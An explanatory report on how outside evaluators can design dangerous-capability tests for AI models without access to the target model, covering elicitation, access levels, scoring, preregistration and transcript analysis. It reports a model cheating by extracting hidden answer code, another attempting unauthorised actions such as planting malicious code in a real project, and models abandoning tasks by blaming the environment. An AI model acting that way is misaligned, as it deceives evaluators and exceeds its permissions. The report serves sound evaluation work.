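# Can Evaluators Design Dangerous Capability Tests Without Ever Seeing the Model?

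## What it means to test a model without seeing it

A dangerous capability test is a set of tasks that checks whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. A test of hacking ability, for example, might give a model access to a mock company network and record how far it gets. AI developers run these tests on their own models before release, and they also ask government institutes, non-profit research groups and specialist firms to run them. The results help developers decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to add.

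Outside evaluators seldom have unrestricted access to the target model, the one being tested. They may get it for a few days before launch, or they may send their tasks to the developer and get back a table of scores. Sometimes they have no access until the public release. They therefore have to do most of the work beforehand: writing the tasks and instructions, building the tools, and deciding how much computation each attempt may use. In a blind test, evaluators finalize all of this without running the target model.

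Evaluators can design much of a good test without seeing the target model, including what to measure, the tasks and the scoring. If a model then breaks into a mock network without cheating, it has shown that it can. A low score is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may lack the ability or the test may have failed to bring it out, and someone who has never watched the model work has few ways to tell which.

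### How a test can miss an ability

Elicitation is work done after training to bring out what a model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the methods the institute uses: rewording the prompt, adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further on relevant material (fine-tuning), getting round its safeguards, and building software around it, called a scaffold. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to act on a computer. In a "capture the flag" task, where the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, the scaffold passes the model's commands to a terminal, returns the output, handles errors and repeats the process until the model finds the flag or the budget runs out.

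Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 such puzzles with a bare prompt and 45 with a debugger and a second try. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test records and the score the same model would reach with better elicitation. Here the bare test has a gap of at least 25 points, and it could be larger because nobody knows the highest score the model could reach. The AI Security Institute wrote after its first year that it was still a long way from claiming results close to what a well-motivated attacker could get out of a model.

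When the gap is wide enough to hide a dangerous ability altogether, the result is a false negative. Results from SecureBio, a group that tests what models know about biology, show how this can happen. On its questions about pathology and molecular biology, one unreleased model beat every other model except Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4. Those two refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions and came out ahead only when refused questions were excluded. If an evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, a model that refuses 90 percent of a test cannot score above 10 percent, however much it knows. SecureBio could see the refusals and corrected for them, which an evaluator who receives only a total score cannot do.

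### Weights, queries and revisions

Saying that an evaluator has not "seen" a model can mean different things. It may mean that the evaluator does not have the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone with the weights can run the model at will, train it further and inspect its inner workings. For most leading Western models, no outsider has them. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, lists 15 of its evaluation reports, up to September 2026, alongside its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It did 12 of the evaluations in partnership with the developer. The other three were of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their weights.

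Or they may mean that the evaluator cannot query the model, that is, send it text and read its replies. An evaluator can query a model without having its weights. METR (2026), for example, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's servers. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version, to a "railfree" version and to the model's raw reasoning.

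That evaluation also shows how important it is to read the model's attempts. METR was estimating a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. If someone else had run the tasks under a scoring rule written in advance and sent back only one number, METR would have had no sign that anything was wrong with it.

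To design a good test, an evaluator most needs to be able to revise it after watching the model work. The evaluator reads the transcripts (full records of what the model read, wrote and did), notices that the model misunderstood an instruction or that a tool crashed, fixes the problem and runs the task again. METR, for instance, suspects that the wording of its prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, and an evaluator can change such wording after a first run. Access to the weights does not by itself reveal these problems. An evaluator with only API access and a month to work can revise the test many times, while one with the weights but only an afternoon would still be scoring a first draft.

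Because its testing windows are short, the AI Security Institute "preregisters" its evaluations, which means staff write and approve the tasks, the scoring, the analysis and even a draft report before they have access to the model. Even this well-funded team, which plans as far ahead as it can, leaves the final prompts, tool setup and model settings open until it has access and can tune them. In a blind test, evaluators have to make those decisions by guesswork or by analogy with other models.

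Evaluators who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score can overstate what the model can do, so the institute keeps one set of tasks for tuning and another for scoring.

### Why evaluators go without

Developers have several reasons to guard a model's weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars and cite both commercial concerns and governments' concerns about theft. More limited access can also leak secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Such details are valuable because better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Developers are also wary of lending out a helpful-only model, a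 version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because someone could misuse it to cause harm.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts from laboratories, governments and evaluation groups to sort the dangers of third-party access into seven categories. Some are obvious, such as model theft, stolen credentials and accidental exposure. A less obvious one is "access persistence", where an evaluator keeps access after the job ends. They found that developers restricted access out of fear while evaluators got less than they needed. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project, but this report is not the only support for the laboratories' position.

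Evaluators also have information to protect. A developer could log the questions they send through its API, and the questions could end up in the training data of the next model, which would then do well from memory. Questions about cyberattacks or pathogens may themselves be hazardous. And if a developer knows exactly how the scoring works, it can build a model to get the score it wants. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test whose organisers ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept the fully held-out set away from the company's servers.

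They also state the conflict in set notation. The developer M and the evaluator E each have information they want to keep private (P_M and P_E) and information they require from the other side (R_M and R_E). If P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide, which creates a privacy problem. A helpful-only model can easily fall into this overlap. If P_E ∩ R_M is not empty either, the problem is mutual. This overlap can include details of the evaluator's methods, when the developer wants to know what outsiders are doing with its model.

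The simplest way to test a model without seeing it is for the evaluator to give the test to the developer's staff to run. This keeps the model private but reveals the questions to the developer. In a double-blind evaluation, neither side sees the other's material, so both the model and the questions stay private. With either method, the evaluator cannot watch the test run and revise it.

Release dates are the other constraint. A long testing period ties up the developer's staff and can delay a launch. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so that the version the evaluators tested differs from the one the public gets.

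### What access consists of

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) split access into model access, information about the model, and time. Model access ranges from none before release to white-box access, which gives evaluators full access to the internals. Between these are black-box access, which allows only querying, and grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the internals and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. Information covers the training data, how the developer deploys the model, its internal test results and its safeguards. They combine model access, information and time into three access levels, each including everything in the level before.

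| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only model, raw reasoning and the option to switch safety filters off | System prompt, available tools, topics in or left out of the training data, brief assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
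| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, word probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Adds tool configurations, settings used at run time and a description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Adds the model's internal states and training signals, fine-tuning towards any objective, and direct access to the safety filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, the developer's scaffold design, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A step-change in capability, or a release that hangs on the result |

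Charnock and colleagues think developers could grant AL2 today without much added risk. They know of no case in which outside evaluators had white-box access to a closed model, but they worked from public information, so private arrangements may allow more. They also warn against trading one kind of access for another. Word probabilities can partly make up for limited time, because they give a steadier estimate from fewer runs, but extra documents don't help a team much if it has no time to read them.

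The scheme has no separate entry for revising a test, which in practice falls under time. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the particular model or re-run tests that failed. A team that can query a model freely, but only for three days, is therefore close to running a blind test. The levels are a little inconsistent here. The paper describes evaluators at AL1 as having too little time to re-run or tailor their tests, but gives them the same 20 days that it elsewhere treats as enough to do both.

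### How long evaluators get

The 20 days come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for enough time to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse an evaluation, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues treat this figure as the minimum, though it is open to argument. The Code also forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside test runs without the evaluators' permission, which in principle solves part of the evaluators' privacy problem.

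In practice, evaluators have had much less time. The UK institute got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model on 29 September. Charnock and colleagues report that the institute had less than a week of access, as did Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own. OpenAI gave evaluators more time that year, but the longest continuous access it had given any outside evaluator was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

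Testing windows did not lengthen in early 2026. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* has the fullest collection of published figures, which miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked, mostly against developers' own documents. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and its American counterpart had a week. Apollo gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments would take too long to develop. SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April. Many developers publish no figures, so the typical window could be longer or shorter than these. Under the testing tiers the UK institute described after its first year, three days is enough only for automated tests. Eliciting abilities by hand takes one to two weeks, and full testing by human experts takes several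 weeks.

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the federal government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, so the American maximum roughly equals the European benchmark. But it applies only to the government and only to models that officials designate for their advanced cyber capabilities, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, objected to the longer period and praised the shorter one because laboratories could comply without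 delaying their releases.

Then evaluators outside the United States found that they could lose access altogether. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The institute had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, only weeks earlier. In those cyber tests it found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real software project (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). At launch only selected American organisations could use the new model, and neither Anthropic nor the British government had said whether the institute would get it later. A later review could still find problems, but too late to change the safeguards before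 launch.

The reason for the change seems to have been political. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. An official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models. On 12 October the British government announced that its testers would keep their early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" of testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last, since Britain was relying on someone else's technology.

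## Deciding what to measure before any model is available

An evaluator who has never queried the target model can still decide what harm to worry about, who would cause it, what ability it requires, which tasks to use as proxies for that ability, how to score them, how to compare the scores with people's, and what score should trigger action. An evaluator who discovers a mistake in these decisions during a three-day testing window has no time to build new tasks.

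Two official guides cover part of this work. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, which advises outside evaluators. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft first covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, then running tests and reporting results.

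The Network assumes that evaluators will use existing tests, so it doesn't explain how to build new ones. It also leaves out agent evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, as it must to break into a computer network. For those, it refers readers to NIST's draft and an example protocol from METR. In August, NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations; ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) summarises it. A team writing a new hacking test therefore has to combine guidance from several documents.

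### The threat and the actor

Suppose an evaluator fears that a criminal gang will use a model to break into a company's network and hold its files for ransom. Before writing any tasks, the evaluator has to decide how skilled the gang is, how much it can spend, whether it already has a stolen password and how well the company defends itself. The answers don't depend on which model the gang uses, but they change what the test should measure. Amateurs need a model that can do the whole job, while skilled hackers may only need help with the hardest step.

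METR's protocol covers AI systems that can carry out serious harmful tasks from start to finish without people being the bottleneck. A person may still start the system, for instance by stealing the model and instructing it. METR also lists harms that the protocol would not catch, such as advice that lets many more people engineer a pandemic, so anyone who later reads a low score can see which dangers it doesn't cover.

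If harm occurs in a way the test didn't cover, the evaluator chose the threat badly. The test conditions may also be easier than those a real attacker would face. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute's first two cyber ranges (mock company networks) had no defenders, and the model started with a foothold inside. Beating them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. METR expects each new generation of models to reveal new risks, or unexpected obstacles to old ones, so evaluators need to revisit even a carefully written threat once the model is available.

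### The capability and the tasks

The next step is to define the ability, which the Network calls the "measurement construct". The Network asks for a precise definition, a list of what the definition excludes, and separate measurements of any component skills. In the ransom case, these skills might be finding a flaw, using it to get in, moving between machines and avoiding detection. With only one score for the whole attack, an evaluator can't tell a model that lacks one of these skills from a model that lacks them all.

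The tasks then have to require that ability. NIST warns that people often claim an AI system can reason mathematically when the test only measured how accurately it answered maths problems. A multiple-choice exam on hacking has the same weakness, because a model could pass it and still be very bad at hacking from a terminal. More realistic tasks cost more, and law and ethics limit how realistic they can be. The Network also points out that automatic scoring encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily mark. For example, it is much easier for a program to check whether a model reached a file than whether a security team would have noticed.

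Some bad choices about what to measure produce odd results. METR expects a model to do better as tasks get easier and to approach 100 percent on the easiest. If a model fails tasks that take a person two minutes but solves ones that take a day, the tasks are probably broken or measure something the evaluator didn't intend. Other bad choices are harder to notice. METR and the research group Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a set of longer coding tasks. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a critique of METR's measurements, a METR researcher said the tasks were less representative of METR's existing suite than it had hoped.

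### The scoring rule

Evaluators can safely fix most of the scoring early. The Network wants the same scoring criteria for every model, even where prompts have to differ, because otherwise two models might score differently only because they were marked differently. A hidden string of characters is easy to score, but a long written answer needs a rubric, a guide to what earns each mark. The Network accepts that evaluators may have to revise the rubric after seeing early answers. In a blind test, those answers have to come from other models.

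The rule should also cover cheating, refusals and unreadable output. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR treated cheating, and an evaluator who sees such figures before choosing between them can pick the convenient one.

Evaluators face a similar choice about repeated attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten has an average score of 10 percent, but a gang that can make ten independent attempts has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). If attempts take little money or effort and failure carries little risk, the second figure is the better measure of the threat.

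Then the evaluator has to combine tasks of different difficulty. METR's protocol sorts them into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take 1 to 4 minutes, and each further level takes four times as long, up to level 6 at roughly 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds the averages to get a total L, and converts it into a time horizon in hours:

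H = 4^L / 60

Because each level has a fixed weight, the evaluator can add tasks to a level without shifting the expected score, and so without having to reset the thresholds. Two of METR's invented examples show a drawback:

| Time a person needs | Model A's success rate | Model B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–15 minutes | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 15–60 minutes | 0.95 | 0.60 |
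| 1–4 hours | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 4–16 hours | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 16–64 hours | 0 | 0.30 |
| 64–256 hours | 0 | 0.20 |
| **Horizon** | **8.2 hours** | **2.8 hours** |

Model A scores almost three times as high as Model B, but only Model B ever completes the longest tasks. METR's example of such a task is writing a worm that turns a network into a botnet. If one success is enough to do the damage, Model B is more dangerous, and an evaluator who had written down the threat first would have reason to report results for the top levels separately.

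### The human baseline

A score of 10 percent could be poor or alarming, depending on how people do on the same tasks. Evaluators can measure human performance long before the target model exists, if they have the resources. The AI Security Institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its "narrow" cyber suite, a set of self-contained hacking problems, and used expert estimates for the rest. According to another reply to the critique of METR, human baselines for two of METR's task collections took several researcher-years of work and are still incomplete.

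Long tasks are the most expensive to time, so human timings are scarcest for the tasks needed to test the strongest models. The institute has only a few for its six longest tasks. If experts' times on a task vary widely, or the estimates are far from measured times, the baseline is weak. Even a good baseline is only a rough guide to what an AI model will find hard, since models fail some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people struggle with.

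### The score that triggers action

To set a threshold under METR's protocol, a developer first decides what probability of catastrophe it will accept. METR's example is less than 1 percent over a laboratory's lifetime, which may mean less than 0.1 percent for the next few increases in scale. The developer then estimates how likely a model with a given score is to cause a catastrophe, and adjusts for what the test may have missed and for later improvements. If a model with an 8-hour horizon could plausibly carry out the attack being tested for, and better elicitation might double a measured horizon, the threshold should be 4 hours at most. A blind test needs a wider margin because the evaluator can't work on the target model to narrow the elicitation gap.

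The numbers that go into such a threshold are mostly guesses. METR offered only one "very conservative" bound, that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe. Even the lowest of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it calculated differently, is far above one hour, so evaluators can no longer use the bound to conclude that a leading model's risk is probably that low. Where nobody can defend a threshold for action, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests setting a lower one that triggers a new risk assessment.

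METR also thinks that when a model crosses an early threshold, the right response will often be to pause and build better tests. But it worries that developers would then be under pressure to design the new tests to give the result they want.

### Preregistration

Preregistration makes this harder. The AI Security Institute uses it to settle its plans before getting access to a model, and the Network also endorses it.

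Psychologists adopted preregistration after many of their findings failed to replicate. In one large project, 97 percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI models are even easier to manipulate, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies. She simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A developer with a launch date could similarly vary a hacking test until the model scored low, and an evaluator who wanted attention could vary it until the model scored high. Neither could do this if they had to settle the test before running the model.

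Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested a procedure close to a blind test. Researchers settle their method on current models, register it, and run it on the next eligible model to be released. The team checked whether this stops people from tuning for a false result by using tasks with known answers. In one task, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, the team found 23 cases in which a model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written. In 17 of those cases, the next model did not repeat the error. In a second task, judging which of two days' meals had fewer calories, 32 of 44 false results did not carry over to the next model. The team then registered its own method in March 2026,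 six days before the release of Grok 4.20, and six of seven false results did not carry over to that model.

Some of this is probably noise. A false result in the meals task needed only 53 of 100 answers to favour the second day, which would happen about 31 percent of the time if a model guessed at random. False results carried over at close to that rate, 12 times in 44. But preregistration protects against chance results as well as deliberate tuning, and here it barely reduced the chance of detecting a real difference. When the researchers built one into the meals data, the next model detected it about as often as the original model did on a second run.

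Fixed prompts failed completely on some models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave no usable results on either task, and under the team's rules a researcher would move on to the next eligible model. Someone testing a particular model for dangerous abilities can't switch to another one. The plan for a blind test should say that too many invalid answers or refusals void the result, so that nobody reports them as a low score. As Vaccaro recommends, it should also give the history of the pilot runs, including how many prompts the evaluators tried and on which models.

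### Stating the assumptions

A preregistered test can still rest on bad assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that evaluators should openly state and defend their assumptions whenever a test supports a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe. The follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), identifies two assumptions that safety cases often need. One is that a model that doesn't show an ability in testing probably can't use it to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will see weaker, precursor abilities before dangerous ones develop.

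For a blind test, these come down to at least six assumptions:

- The threat model covers the main ways in which the model could cause the harm.
- Any model that could cause the harm could also do the tasks.
- Precursor abilities appear early enough for someone to test for them and respond.
- Prompts, tools and budgets that worked for other models also suit this one.
- The model tries its best, and it has not seen the answers in training.
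- The hardest tasks are beyond what the model can do.

Security or biology experts can debate the first two assumptions before anyone has access to the model. The fourth makes a blind test different, and nobody can check it without running the target model. Writing it down lets readers see what a low score depends on, though it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true. The last assumption failed repeatedly in 2026.

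### How hard the tasks should be

The difficulty range is the hardest choice to make in advance because it depends on how good the target model will be. If the tasks are too easy, the test becomes what evaluators call saturated, meaning every strong model scores close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. If the tasks are too hard, every model scores zero until one suddenly solves some of them.

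The AI Security Institute had the first problem with its narrow cyber suite. The longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the institute removed its token limit. Without that limit, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a time horizon.

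A saturated test still shows that a model is capable, but not how capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the two were too close to saturation to show it. Small decisions in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less.

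Evaluators can estimate how long the tasks in a test will need to be. A model's horizon here is the length of cyber task it completes 80 percent of the time. If the best models have a horizon of h hours when evaluators design the test, and it doubles every d months, then after t months it will be h × 2^(t/d) hours. In February 2026 the institute put the doubling time at 4.7 months. Suppose the horizon is 2 hours when work on a test begins, and the work takes six months. When the test is finished, the horizon will be 2 × 2^(6/4.7), or about 4.8 hours. A year after work began, it will be 11.7 hours, almost the length of the longest task in the institute's suite. The test needs tasks much longer than the projected horizon, because evaluators can only locate a horizon by including tasks on which the model often fails. For a model with a 4.8-hour horizon, that could mean tasks of 10, 20 and 40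 hours.

The forecast is unreliable. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would have put the six-month figure at only 3.4 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

Building harder tasks takes long enough for models to catch up. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its task suite as nearly saturated even though METR had already expanded it, and models had partly saturated MirrorCode before it was finished. The AI Security Institute spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, and expected it to last for some time (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). The range had stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that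 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

If an evaluator only counts complete break-ins, the score on a range like this jumps from zero to 100 percent without warning. Partial credit shows progress before the first full success. The institute divides an earlier range, The Last Ones, into 32 steps and records how many each model completes. A blind test also needs some easy tasks, because if a capable model fails those, the cause is probably a broken tool or a confusing instruction.

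Evaluators may soon be unable to create tasks that cover the top of the range. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher doubts that colleagues can create software tasks hard enough to measure the best agents through the end of 2026, and guesses that time horizons will exceed 100 hours by then. An evaluator whose longest task takes 12 hours could report only that such a model's horizon was too long to measure with those tasks.

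## Debugging the tests on stand-in models

New tasks usually contain mistakes. An instruction leaves out a file name, a tool crashes on long input, or the scorer rejects a correct answer because of a stray space. Evaluators who can query the target model find many of these mistakes by watching it fail. In a blind test they have to find them with people, scripts and stand-in models, which are other models, usually older or open-weight, that they can run as often as they like. A sensible order starts with the cheapest checks:

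| Step | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A person, or a script with a known solution, completes every task | Impossible tasks, missing files, a scorer that rejects correct work | Unclear instructions, unintended shortcuts |
| 2. A mock interface takes the model's place | Connection errors, unreadable messages, lost results | Everything that depends on a model's ability or behaviour |
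| 3. A weak, cheap model attempts the tasks | Missing tools, confusing instructions, obvious shortcuts | Faults late in a task, which it never reaches |
| 4. The strongest public model attempts them, ideally the target's predecessor | Faults further into the tasks, subtler shortcuts | Faults that only the target would run into |

After steps 3 and 4, the evaluator reads the transcripts, fixes what is broken and starts again from step 1, because a fix can break something else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who adjust a test this way to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

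### Solving the tasks without a model

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a test of an agent. A model should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested (task validity), and a passing score should mean that the model completed the task (outcome validity). The team checked ten popular agent tests against a list of common faults. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. Leading AI companies relied on many of these tests, so a new test that a small team writes against a deadline probably has faults too.

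Some faults let a model pass without doing anything. In τ-bench, a model plays an airline's customer service agent, and some customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct response leaves the booking database unchanged. A program that did nothing therefore passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 percent. Evaluators can run a do-nothing program at almost no cost before they involve any model.

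Other faults make a task impossible. OSWorld tests whether a model can use ordinary computer programs, and its scorer looked for particular elements on live websites. The websites changed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the web browser section and lowered one leading open model's score there by 28 percentage points. Running a known solution to each task shortly before the test would have exposed the problem, because the scorer would have rejected correct work. Zhu and colleagues advise evaluators to freeze the environment so that it can't change, to clear out leftover data between tasks, and to stop a run when an outside service fails.

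But a known solution follows only one route, and the scorer also has to reject wrong answers. KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics chips, tested each answer on random inputs that varied in value but never in shape, and it overstated the share of correct answers by about 31 percentage points. CVE-Bench, a hacking test, had a scorer that searched a log for a command without checking whether the database had executed it, which inflated results by 32.5 percent. To catch these faults, evaluators can test the scorer on handwritten wrong answers and unusual correct ones. When an AI model does the scoring, the Network recommends comparing its scores with human scores on a representative sample.

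### What a mock interface can check

A mock interface accepts and returns data in the target model's format but has none of its abilities. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, used mocks when it tried a double-blind evaluation with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. The evaluation ran in a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps a computation private. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, each side supplied a fabricated version of its confidential material with the same attributes and interfaces as the original, and a researcher could write and try out the evaluation code on these versions.

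A trial on a mock model shows whether the evaluator's program can send a task, read the reply and save the score. The mock should also return awkward replies, such as an empty message, a refusal, a half-finished command or a text far longer than expected. The evaluator can then check that the program doesn't crash and that it records a refusal as a refusal rather than a wrong answer.

A mock gives canned replies, so it never misreads an instruction or tries to use a missing tool. If all 100 tasks run smoothly on it, the evaluator learns only that data passes through the system from end to end, not whether the tasks make sense. The pilot also couldn't test how well code written on a mock would suit a modern agent, because it used GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's confidential model.

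### Running the tasks on real models

The first real model can be weak, because it doesn't have to succeed to be useful. If it tries to use a program that isn't installed, or uses up its whole budget on a misunderstanding, the evaluator has found a fault for very little money. A weak model's success on the hardest tasks may also point to a fault. In CVE-Bench, agents repeatedly succeeded at one kind of attack during trial runs, and Zhu and colleagues traced this to a server the agents should not have been able to contact directly. Blocking that access lowered success rates by 10 percent.

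Stronger models get further into the tasks, and comparing several models reveals faults that a single model would not. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) revisited τ-bench's 50 airline tasks with 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed and tasks that more capable models failed more often than less capable ones. AI judges then read the transcripts alongside the official answers, and the team checked the results by hand.

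Half the tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy that the model had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. When the team dropped all 25, the average share of tasks that the best available models got right five times out of five rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. This implies that the models got less than 2 percent of the faulty tasks right all five times, even though a program that did nothing could pass more than a third of the full test. Models might not score 40 percent on repaired versions, because some of the dropped tasks may be hard as well as faulty.

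Many of the faults that stand-ins reveal are mundane. In research that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks on some tests, and adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10 percent. These are spurious failures, caused by easily fixed obstacles rather than a lack of ability. Evaluators with access to the target model also check for spurious failures when testing it, but each one they remove beforehand saves testing time.

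### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators can rarely tell what went wrong from a stand-in's score alone, so they have to read transcripts of its runs. Staff of the UK institute, METR and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within NIST, wrote a guide to this with academics, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). They suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. They single out runs that hit a limit or a tool error, runs that succeeded after suspiciously few steps, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. A text search for messages such as "command not found" also turns up many broken tools.

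Their worked example shows how easily evaluators can miss a refusal. They ran Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ten times and got lower scores than expected. In some low-scoring transcripts, models had declined steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only a few of these cases, because models refuse in different words, especially from one generation to the next. So the team had an AI model sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Its labels matched a researcher's 99 percent of the time.

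Even then, the team noticed that some models abandoned a task by declaring it unsolvable or blaming the environment, so it had to widen its definition of an indirect refusal. It checked the wider definition against the same labelled transcripts, although Kirgis and colleagues recommend using a fresh set where possible. In a blind test, evaluators can develop a refusal detector only on stand-ins. They should expect it to miss some of the target's refusals, and should ask whether the developer will share the target's transcripts.

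Evaluators soon have more transcripts than they can read. *Transect* (Pilditch and Voudouris, 2026) describes a test of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels. AI models can read that much, but the evaluator still decides what to ask them, and different questions can lead to different conclusions. The paper's software therefore helps evaluators check each interpretation against the transcript. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes automated checks for tool failures, tasks that a model can pass by guessing, and problems with the answer format.

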